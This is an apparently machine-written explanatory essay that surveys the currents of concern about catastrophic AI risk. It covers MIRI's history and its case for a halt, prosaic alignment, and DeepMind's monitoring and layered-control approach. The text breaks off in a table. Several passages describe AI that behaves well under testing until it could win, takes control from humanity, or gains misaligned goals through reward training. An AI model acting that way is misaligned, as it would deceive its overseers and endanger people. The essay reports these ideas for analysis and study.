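# The different schools of thought behind concern about catastrophic AI risk

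## What concern, current and ideology mean

Concern about catastrophic AI risk is the judgement that the probability of advanced artificial intelligence causing a catastrophe is high enough to act on. People who hold it include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, along with philosophers, economists and employees of the companies that build AI. They agree on little else. Some expect AI systems to pursue goals that nobody gave them, while others expect the systems to follow orders and fear what people will tell them to do.

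A current is a group of people and writings that share a diagnosis of the danger, a way of studying it and usually a remedy. People dispute whether the currents are separate schools of thought or branches of one ideology, and nobody can settle this without first saying what would count as one ideology.

### The basic terms

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a society or the world. An existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might be existential even if it killed no one.

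Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern system by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers based on examples or a score, rather than writing its goals line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The objective may be a poor proxy for what the developer wanted, or the system may learn a goal that fits its training data and then apply it wrongly in new situations. The report's definition of misalignment leaves open whether the intentions that count are those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole, so a system could be aligned with the company that owns it and misaligned with everyone else.

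Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human to far superhuman ability. People could notice and correct failures during a takeoff lasting twenty years, but probably not during one lasting a few weeks.

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at effectively zero. Such figures are hard to compare because people may be answering different questions. Someone who gives superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and disaster a 20% chance if it does, could report a p(doom) of either 20% or 10%, depending on whether the question assumes that the AI arrives. People also differ on the time period they consider and on whether "doom" requires everyone to die.

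### Five things a worried researcher may hold

A researcher who worries about catastrophic AI risk has views on where the danger comes from, how likely it is, which values make the outcome bad, how to study the danger, and what to do about it. A p(doom), the researcher's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, gives only the likelihood, and gives it imprecisely.

Diagnoses fall into three broad families. The first is misalignment, in which an AI pursues the wrong goals and is too capable for anyone to stop. The second is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an obedient system to cause harm, for instance to design a pathogen. The third is structural risk, which arises from competition, institutions or concentrated power even if each AI system does what its owner wants. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI in nearly the same way, into malfunctions, malicious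 use and systemic risks, but their categories also include many risks that are not catastrophic, such as ordinary unreliability and effects on jobs.

The diagnoses differ in how much worry would remain if alignment were solved and every AI system did what its owner wanted. A researcher who diagnosed misalignment could mostly stop worrying. One who diagnosed misuse could not, because terrorists could own these systems too. One who diagnosed structural risk would also still worry, because that argument doesn't depend on a disobedient system or a malicious owner.

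These categories overlap. Bengio and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom", in which competition drives actors to cut safety precautions to gain an advantage. If a firm in such a race releases a misaligned system that does terrible damage, that is probably a case of both misalignment and structural risk. Two people may agree on how the damage would happen and still disagree about which step to prevent. Another borderline case is what the same report calls passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, without any AI system acting against them.

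Values are separate from diagnosis. Two people can expect the same outcome but disagree about why it is bad, or agree that it would be bad but disagree about whether it will happen. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments that leading AI optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, suggests that the second kind of disagreement is more common, since the disputes are mostly about causal models and forecasts and less about morals. This is only limited support for keeping values and diagnosis apart, because podcast guests are an odd sample and comparing optimists with pessimists doesn't show what divides the pessimists from one another.

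Method covers what a person accepts as evidence, such as an argument about how any sufficiently capable agent would behave, an experiment on an existing model, or the history of earlier technologies. Proposed remedies include halting AI development, doing technical research while development continues, and breaking up AI companies.

Now take two invented researchers, Marta and Daniel, who both give a p(doom) of 20%.

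Marta thinks training will give AI systems goals their developers never wanted. Her 20% is the chance of human extinction if anyone builds AI far beyond human ability, and she thinks there is an even chance that someone will. She thinks extinction would be terrible mainly because future generations would never live. She works from theory because the systems that worry her do not exist yet. She wants governments to agree on a halt.

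Daniel expects AI to do as it is told. He worries that companies and governments will replace workers, soldiers and officials with it, until ordinary people have no leverage over those who rule them. His 20% is the unconditional probability that this happens irreversibly by 2100, whether or not anyone dies. He thinks this would be bad because people alive now have a right to govern themselves. He studies the history of institutions, and he wants antitrust law and public oversight.

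The figure Marta and Daniel seemed to agree on therefore refers to different events under different conditions. Their remedies may even conflict, because Daniel could well see a halt enforced by a few powerful states as a step towards the concentration of power he fears. Convincing experiments showing that trained systems reliably adopt the goals their developers intend should lower Marta's number but leave Daniel's unchanged or raise it slightly, since obedient machines would be more useful to a would-be autocrat.

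### The main currents

Real positions cluster more than invented ones. Four currents recur in the literature:

| Current | In one line |
|---|---|
| The MIRI view | Superhuman AI built by present methods would almost certainly kill everyone (the name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) |
| Prosaic alignment | Advanced AI will resemble today's trained neural networks, so researchers can seek safety by experimenting on those |
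| Senior academic scientists | Leading figures of AI research, Hinton and Bengio among them, warn that their own field may produce a catastrophe |
| Structural risk | Competition, institutions or concentrated power could bring disaster even if every AI system does what its owner wants |

The rows group people by different criteria. The scientists are grouped by their professional standing, and a scientist could accept any of the three diagnoses. A person can also belong to two rows at once.

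The table leaves out some names that often come up in these debates but don't refer to a particular view of what AI will do. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and is a large funder of AI safety work. Longtermism is the view that affecting the far future for the better is a key moral priority. The rationalists are the community around the forum LessWrong, who aim to reason better and were among the early participants in debates about AI risk.

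Moral outlooks in particular do not correspond one-to-one with the rows. A longtermist may fear misaligned machines or a permanent dictatorship, since either would spoil the far future. The MIRI view does not depend on longtermism, because anyone who cares about their children has reason enough to object if AI is going to kill everyone within a few decades. Someone who worries most about s-risk, the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, could expect that suffering to come from a misaligned system or from a cruel ruler with an aligned one.

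### A test for ideology

An ideology here means a set of factual beliefs, values and prescriptions that gives its holders a shared identity, and in which holding one predicts holding the rest. Political scientists have long studied this kind of prediction. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, thought the word "ideology" had become muddled and preferred "belief system", meaning ideas and attitudes held together by some form of "constraint". At a given moment, constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one of them. For example, an American who opposed expanding Social Security was probably a conservative, and probably also opposed nationalising industries and a steeply progressive income tax. Constraint varies in degree and, as Coppock and Green (2022) recount, Converse measured it by correlating survey answers on different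 policies, and found weak correlations in the mass public.

If the currents of concern about AI were one ideology, a person's answer on one of the five points (diagnosis, probability, values, method, remedy) would predict their answers on the others. Suppose 40% of worried researchers want a halt. If about 40% of those who diagnose misalignment also want one, knowing a researcher's diagnosis wouldn't help predict whether they favor that remedy. If 90% do, the diagnosis and the remedy are closely linked.

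The comparison has to include only people who are worried about catastrophic AI risk. People who think the whole subject is nonsense reject the diagnoses, the high probabilities and the remedies together, so including them would produce correlations between these views. Those correlations would reflect the undisputed divide between believers and sceptics, whether or not the believers agree with one another.

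Converse also considered how beliefs change over time. When new information forces a person to give up one of two beliefs, the one that survives is the more "central". Suppose Marta becomes convinced that alignment is easy. If she stops calling for a halt, her position depended on her belief that alignment is hard. If she promptly finds another reason for a halt, the halt was the more central belief, and her position looks much more ideological.

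A strong correlation would still need interpreting. Some constraint is logical, since nobody can consistently want higher public spending, lower revenue and a better-balanced budget. In the same way, a person who believes that building superhuman AI means near-certain death does not need an ideology to oppose building it. But Converse held that most constraint is social. A few people assemble ideas into a whole, the ideas spread as "packages", and the people who receive them learn which ideas go together, often without learning why. The package seems logical to the people who hold it. Visitors who knew the Amish, for example, assumed that plain dress went with suspicion of machinery, so they were surprised to find that the Shakers, another sect that had withdrawn from the world, prized technical progress and had built a prototype of the washing machine.

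Common origins, friendship or shared funding would not alone prove that people belong to the same school of thought, because the test is what they believe. Two students of one teacher can spend their careers arguing against each other. A foundation can fund both a project on halting AI and one on training it more safely, although the two grantees propose different remedies.

Such ties may explain an observed correlation. People in the same niche share interests and information, and Converse compares the result to a spurious correlation, in which two things go together because a third causes both. If a funder happens to favour applicants who worry about misalignment and applicants who run experiments, its grantees will tend to do both, though neither leads to the other. A survey of only those grantees would make the two look more like parts of an ideology than they are.

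Judging a movement by its founders can also mislead. A legislator who insists on cutting taxes probably opposes expanding welfare, but Converse warned against assuming the same of a voter who supports that legislator for the tax cuts. Likewise, a coherent system of ideas in a current's leading essays is weak evidence of what the people who read them and took a job in the field believe.

### Who counts as working on AI safety

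The test requires choosing whom to ask, and "AI safety researchers" can refer to different groups depending on how the field is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three conceptions of the field. On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. These harms include bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy, the usual subjects of AI ethics. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats the field as a branch of safety engineering and so restricts its methods.

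Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest that many people in the field would probably endorse the Safety Conception if asked, yet members of the field often speak and act in ways that fit one of the narrower conceptions. They think the field should adopt the broader Safety Conception, for two reasons. First, it better explains why the field's standard work belongs together. Interpretability research, which tries to understand a model's inner workings, concerns present systems as much as future ones, and a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. Second, the Engineering Conception excludes theoretical questions that nearly everyone regards as central, such as whether intelligent agents in general have reason to seek power.

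Their other, practical reason is that a field that ranks projects and picks experts purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent should prevent more harm than a field that rules out some projects in advance. They respond to the worry that work on catastrophes would then suffer by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect it does not. They conclude, among other things, that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

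The practical argument is weaker than the explanatory one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the broad field ranks projects on merit, and a field that does so will do better than one that does not. An actual broad field would have its own fashions and rivalries, and might spread its effort thinly over problems that have little in common. Specialisation can also be useful. Nobody thinks, for example, that cancer research does harm by leaving out other medical problems.

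People draw the line in different places. Even the broad conception leaves out much work on power and legitimacy, which is about who has the right to decide and may not involve harm, so some people who study structural risk would fall partly outside it. Bengio and colleagues moved the line between editions of their report. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

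The definition of "AI safety researchers" can decide in advance whether they appear to share an ideology. Those recruited by the Catastrophic Conception will agree that catastrophe is important, because they were selected for that view. The place of recruitment has a similar effect. Field found most of the safety researchers for a survey of AI experts through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, where they may have picked up the same package of beliefs.

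## The historical record of where the currents began

The idea that machines might take control of the world is about as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people. He said people should expect the machines to take over at some stage, as described in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but he offered no remedy.

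I. J. Good was a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that human survival depended on the "early construction" of a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

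Almost anyone can claim descent from Good's paper, citing its opening to argue for hurrying or its proviso to argue for stopping. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge claims Good as a forerunner in *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, which wrongly places the paper in *New Scientist* (it appeared in *Advances in Computers*). Such a claim, made fifty years later, is weak evidence of influence. The novelist Vernor Vinge's use of Good's passage in *Technological Singularity*, his 1993 essay on the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, is better evidence, because the first organisation devoted to the subject took its name from the Singularity.

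### Yudkowsky's plan to hurry, and his reversal

That organisation came out of internet mailing lists for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out dumber than a human and redesign itself until it was far smarter. Yudkowsky, then twenty, announced the plan on the Extropians mailing list on New Year's Day, with a target date of 2010, though he thought 2005 would be better.

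He was already worried about extinction, but he expected it to come from nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular-scale machines. A superintelligence might prevent that if it arrived first. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an early message in which he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of reaching the Singularity. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for the AI, but he expected nanotechnological war before 2015. By those estimates, the war would probably come first unless somebody sped up the AI, so he wasn't "picky" about the kind of Singularity he would accept. He also reasoned that if moral truths existed, a superintelligence would probably find them.

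The plan treated regulation as an obstacle that supporters should oppose and, if it passed anyway, evade. Yudkowsky thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki. He then changed his mind in two steps. He first accepted that programmers would have to design an AI's benevolence. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described an architecture for doing so, but he did not slow down. The second step came in late 2002, by his own account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), when he realised that AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been fatal if they had worked at all. He had acknowledged the problem in 2001 without feeling that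 failure was really possible, because he had grown up thinking of the future as indestructible. Now he concluded that he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready to write code.

This is a memoir written six years later, and it has the shape of a conversion story. The documents of the time fit it fairly well. In 2003 the institute cancelled Flare, the programming language it had been developing for the project. But in April of that year Yudkowsky was still telling a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers". He had given up the hurry but not the plan to build a superintelligence. The mission on the institute's tax filings moved away from building one only by degrees:

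| Years | Stated mission, as Timelines records it |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and to improve humanity's chance of surviving new technologies |
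| 2013–2015 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", building it only "as necessary" |

The institute also did things that seemed inconsistent with its founder's conversion. In 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. The project's leader, Ben Goertzel, was the institute's director of research until 2010.

The dislike of regulation outlasted the hurry. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any rules Congress enforced would be unworkable. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called it a fundamental error to overlook the political process in making AI safe. By 2003, two people who both wanted safe AI disagreed about how to make it safe.

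Seven years later the institute had a more moderate version of the same view. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) started from Good's intelligence explosion and now treated AI itself as the danger. They thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give competitors, so their main remedy was still to build a friendly AI. They also recommended research on international cooperation to avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. Worries about competition, which now belong mostly to the structural current, were therefore also present at the institute that gave the MIRI view its name.

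### A university institute, a forum and a funder

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. He came from the same circles as Yudkowsky. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose conferences the Singularity Institute sponsored in 2004 and 2005, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for a book Bostrom co-edited on global catastrophic risks. FHI shared those circles' interest in extinction and superintelligence but not their ambition to build anything. It closed in April 2024.

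LessWrong began partly as a recruiting device. In the same April 2003 message, Yudkowsky said he hoped to write a book on human rationality that would attract the programmers he needed. He ended up writing the material as posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson had started in 2006, and used those posts to seed LessWrong in February 2009. That year the institute described the forum as a key venue for recruitment. But readers could accept the lessons on reasoning without accepting Yudkowsky's views on AI, and Hanson himself disagreed with those views. In late 2008 the two debated how suddenly an AI might improve itself.

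Commenters on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* also disagreed about method. One, apparently Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the cautious project would lose the race. Another replied that there was no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing it was a good place to arrive.

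Effective altruists entered the field as critics of the institute, and their movement took up the problem the institute worked on without accepting its argument that it deserved support. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, corresponded about the institute with Jaan Tallinn, one of its donors. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first call. In May 2012 Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending the institute. He went on to help lead Open Philanthropy, which became the field's main funder.

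Funding came from different sources over time. The investor Peter Thiel was an important donor to the Singularity Institute from 2006 to 2015. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, though $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI. Its spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. In 2019, Open Philanthropy also committed $55 million over five years to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in 2022 before the exchange collapsed that November.

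Governments became involved on a large scale in 2023, when Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. Both countries dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. In November of that year, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

### From self-improving code to neural networks

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and members of these older groups together in Puerto Rico. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director that year, later called the meeting a turning point. The resulting open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention the Singularity, so an ordinary computer scientist could sign it without taking a position on extinction.

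*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) kept the old question of how a machine might pursue the wrong objective, but discussed it with examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The paper, whose writers included several researchers at Google and OpenAI, argued that people could discuss such accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. Machine-learning researchers could now run experiments on the problem, and they no longer had to share the concern about superintelligence that had started the research.

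The Singularity Institute, by contrast, had narrowed its focus. It sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the next month. In April 2013 it announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of friendly AI. This work, which aimed to understand an idealised agent before anyone built one, later became known as agent foundations.

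Around 2020, the success of large neural networks gave the experimenters something to study that looked like an early version of what they feared. Chris Olah and his colleagues published work that traced the inner circuits of image-recognition networks, and Anthropic and Redwood Research both started in 2021. These researchers inherited the alignment problem from MIRI but dropped an assumption that Yudkowsky and colleagues had stated in 2010, that powerful AI was mainly a software problem and would require new insight, not just faster hardware. I. J. Good had come closer in 1965, when he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

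### MIRI's turn to advocacy

In January 2024 MIRI announced, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, that research was no longer its top priority. MIRI explained in its newsletter that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to "hit the brakes". In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In December 2024 a member of MIRI's communications team, replying to Roko, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that alignment work continued, "though much less than before".

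MIRI now wanted the kind of agreement that its founder had planned to evade in 2000 and had thought would be hard to enforce in 2010. Converse's test of how central a belief is asks whether it survives new information. Over twenty-four years Yudkowsky and his institute changed their minds about where extinction would come from, whether to hurry and what governments should do, but they kept believing that smarter-than-human AI would decide whether humanity survived. Their remedies were less central and mostly changed when they changed their minds about how hard the problem was, as one would expect if the remedies came from a diagnosis. A less charitable reader could point out that the belief they kept was also the one that made the institute's work important.

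### Counting the events

In July 2026 a LessWrong contributor posted a genealogy of AI safety covering 129 actors, 18 research directions and 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, including foundings, papers, grants and public statements. Work on foundations and strategy, which includes agent foundations, forecasting and FHI's broad thinking about humanity's future, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%.

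Foundational work accounts for 67% of the nine events in the first period, or six events. The last period contains 82 events, excluding grants and other funding, and 6% of those is about five. Taken literally, these figures mean that the recorded amount of foundational work hardly changed while the number of other events grew.

The genealogy warns that its figures measure what the project collected, not what happened in the world. It covers 2024 and 2025 from primary sources, in far more detail than the early years, which rest on later retrospectives, so many early events are missing. It calls the field "almost empty" before 2013 and lists five organizations founded between 2005 and 2012: FHI, MIRI, DeepMind, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. That list leaves out LessWrong, the Singularity Summits, Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky and Karnofsky's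 critique, all of which Timelines records.

The genealogy also dates MIRI from 2005, because it holds that the Singularity Institute turned to AI risk that year. The primary documents contradict this. A note that Yudkowsky added to *The Plan to Singularity* dates the institute's creation to July 2000, *Creating Friendly AI* came out under the institute's name in June 2001, and Yudkowsky dates his reversal to late 2002. The institute's move from Atlanta to California in February 2005 was a relocation, not a change of purpose. A history that begins in 2005 leaves out the years when the founder of the oldest organisation wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible, and so makes the lineage look more consistently cautious than it was.

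Correcting the early record could raise or lower the 67%, since *Creating Friendly AI* would count as foundational work and LessWrong probably as community-building. The general shift towards experiment is still believable. The same author's separate keyword search, which counts each paper once, found 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, although some of that growth may come from researchers adopting the label.

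The explanations for the shift are less well supported, and the author presents them as interpretation. One is that agent foundations faded because abstract theory stopped convincing donors. But the genealogy also lists agent foundations among the directions where funding outpaced published papers. That comparison combines all the years, so it neither supports nor refutes the explanation.

### Shared descent and present belief

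Intellectual descent is good evidence of how ideas travelled. It can explain why researchers in London and Berkeley who have never met use the same vocabulary and worry about the same thought experiment. In the abstract of a Princeton CITP seminar, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues describe an "AI safety epistemic community" that sustains itself through career advice, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions. The record from the Extropians mailing list to LessWrong fits that description well.

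Intellectual origins are a less reliable guide to what any one person now believes. Amodei was on the 2011 call about the Singularity Institute and wrote about AI accidents five years later. He then co-founded a company that builds frontier AI, which the institute wants governments to stop everyone from building.

People can also use a technique without sharing its inventors' reasons for developing it. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues trained AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly as a step towards keeping more capable systems aligned. The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard way to make commercial chatbots helpful. The genealogy's keyword search finds 25 papers on it and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Many of the later researchers were presumably trying to build a better product, and some may think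 the fear of superintelligence is silly.

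## Alignment by prior theory and alignment by experiment

Published arguments are good evidence of what a school of thought claims, but they don't reliably show how many people believe it. In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, answered with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). A commenter then mentioned having written a similar list of objections and kept it private, so a count of published objections a week earlier would have missed at least that one. Yudkowsky asked why the commenter had kept it private, and wondered whether other people were also waiting for Christiano to go first.

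Neither current has an official text. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, complained that they could find no standard argument to answer. They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a canonical case. The book is a fair guide to the MIRI view. The case for prosaic alignment is spread across Christiano's post, a technical paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and a memo by a researcher at Anthropic.

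Both schools hold that a misaligned AI could permanently take control from humanity. They disagree about whether people can learn to prevent this by experimenting on systems too weak to take control.

### The MIRI view

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's governance researchers quote the book's thesis that humans will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. Superintelligence here means AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares object to the way developers make AI now, but in *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, one of the book's online supplements, they write that they see no reason in principle why people with a much better understanding could not build an aligned superintelligence.

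MIRI describes today's AI systems as grown rather than designed, because developers train them instead of writing out their goals. *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case, cites Hinton's comparison of designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. Interpretability researchers can now decode some of what training produces, but MIRI doubts that better decoding would be enough, because the machinery that would make a superintelligence dangerous would also make it competent, leaving no separate bad part to remove. A developer who rejects every system with alarming thoughts may also end up selecting for systems whose alarming thoughts are harder to read.

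MIRI next has to show that a superintelligence would pursue goals, since a chatbot does not obviously do so. It argues that long tasks repeatedly run into obstacles, and that only a system that steers back towards its target gets past them. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plan when an opponent blocks it but keeps trying to win, and it needs no feelings about chess to do this. Companies that want AI to carry out long projects are therefore asking for this persistence, even if they don't think of it that way.

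Persistence in pursuing a goal would be welcome if developers could choose the goal. MIRI thinks they cannot, because training selects for behaviour and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Evolution, for example, selected human ancestors for passing on their genes, and they developed a taste for sweet and fatty food. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that this taste led people to eat healthily until they invented Oreos. Technology had widened a small gap between what people pursued and what evolution rewarded. An AI that is helpful today could likewise have aims that lead it to act unhelpfully once it has more options.

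MIRI regards inner alignment, which means getting a system to adopt a chosen goal, as a more basic problem than choosing a safe goal, because a badly chosen goal can only cause harm if developers are able to give it to the system. The old story of a wish granted too literally illustrates the problem of choosing the wrong goal, not the problem of inner alignment.

A superintelligence with goals unrelated to human welfare could endanger people without hating them. Almost any goal would be easier to reach with more energy and materials and no rivals, and people use resources and might build a second superintelligence. Even a system that saw no threat in people could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, for instance through waste heat from vast engineering projects. As a lower bound on a superintelligence's abilities, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten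 thousand times as fast as humans, or about two hundred years of thought a week. MIRI concedes that running experiments would slow these scientists down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer experiments.

Some optimists reply that trade would protect humans, since in economic theory even a party that is worse at everything has something to offer. MIRI answers that people stopped trading with horses after the car arrived and turned the surplus horses into glue. But many horses are still alive because people are fond of them. A superintelligence with even a slight fondness for people might leave them some room, and whether it would have that fondness depends on how training shapes its goals. Extinction is much less certain if training instils human concerns imperfectly than if it instils goals unrelated to them.

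The next premise is that nobody gets a second attempt. According to Steven Adler's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares see a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their theories only before the gap, but need them to work after it. More testing would not help much, because an obvious strategy for any capable system with the wrong goals would be to behave well until it could win. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power.

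MIRI concludes that governments must stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, a halt that could last for decades. It sees no benefit in the more responsible country getting there first, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty lists fifteen articles, the first modelled on the opening of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Signatories would have to monitor training runs that use more than 10²² arithmetical operations and forbid any that use more than 10²⁴. Post-training, the further training that a developer gives an existing model, would have a lower ceiling of 10²³.

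MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The case for a treaty does not need a figure that high, and the researchers who drafted the treaty ask what governments should do if the chance were "only" 10%. The high figure matters more for ruling out alternatives to a halt. At 10%, a well-funded crash programme of alignment research looks like a serious alternative. MIRI expects such a programme to fail, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one and the work might take several generations.

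Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected that the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Advocates of prosaic alignment have the most to say about the third question.

### Prosaic alignment

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky is also alarming. Among nineteen points of agreement, he wrote that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that people might not agree about the danger beforehand. He also agreed that no existing plan for alignment was likely to work without a lot of revision. He then listed twenty-seven disagreements and admitted that he gave no argument for most of them.

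Many of these disagreements are about whether researchers will get the chance to revise their plans. Christiano thought they would. They could build toy versions of alignment failures, set standards for interpretability that they could not yet meet, and learn by trial and error as people do in other fields. But they would lack pressure to solve alignment, since a company could sell valuable AI products without doing so. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but did not affect the scientific one as much.

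He also wanted to compare training with animal breeding instead of evolution, because developers can deliberately shape training. Christiano thought that humans actively bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely be both, at least across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding carefully, he thought, it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities. He claimed only that the breeding analogy supports a much more tentative conclusion than the evolution analogy does. One commenter who agreed with nearly all of the post was still unsure what the breeding would produce.

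Christiano wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and AI companies have since turned a similar attitude into research programmes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's programme, which concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, the paper proposes identifying dangerous capabilities early and keeping them from hostile users through security, access restrictions and monitoring. Against misalignment, it proposes that developers try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge work that they could not judge alone. Developers should also monitor and restrict the model in case the training has failed, much as a bank limits what any one employee can do. The results would contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use.

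Misuse hardly figures in the MIRI view, because Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect anyone to have an obedient superintelligence to misuse. They also do not think in terms of the second line of defence against misalignment that Shah and colleagues describe. Shah and colleagues need enough layers of protection that a flawed system cannot do irreparable harm, rather than a theory proving that training has fixed the system's goals. That aim is reasonable as long as the system is not clever enough to get through all the layers.

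Hubinger (2025) adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a memo he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, where he leads the alignment stress-testing team. The memo gives his own view, though he places it close to the one labeled as Anthropic's in a chart by Olah. He thinks current models are pretty well aligned. He called it a close decision whether to trust the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, or those of the median human.

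He is nevertheless very worried about later systems, because he thinks researchers have not yet met the hard part of the problem. People can still read through what a model has done and tell whether something is wrong. Once a model's work is beyond their understanding, they will need some other reason to believe that it behaves well. In early 2024 Hubinger gave three routes by which training might produce a misaligned system, with the chance that each would prove a catastrophic problem:

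| Route | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up a model trained only to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Training by reward, which selects a misaligned character from those the model can imitate | 10–15% | Has happened, so far in forms that are easy to detect |
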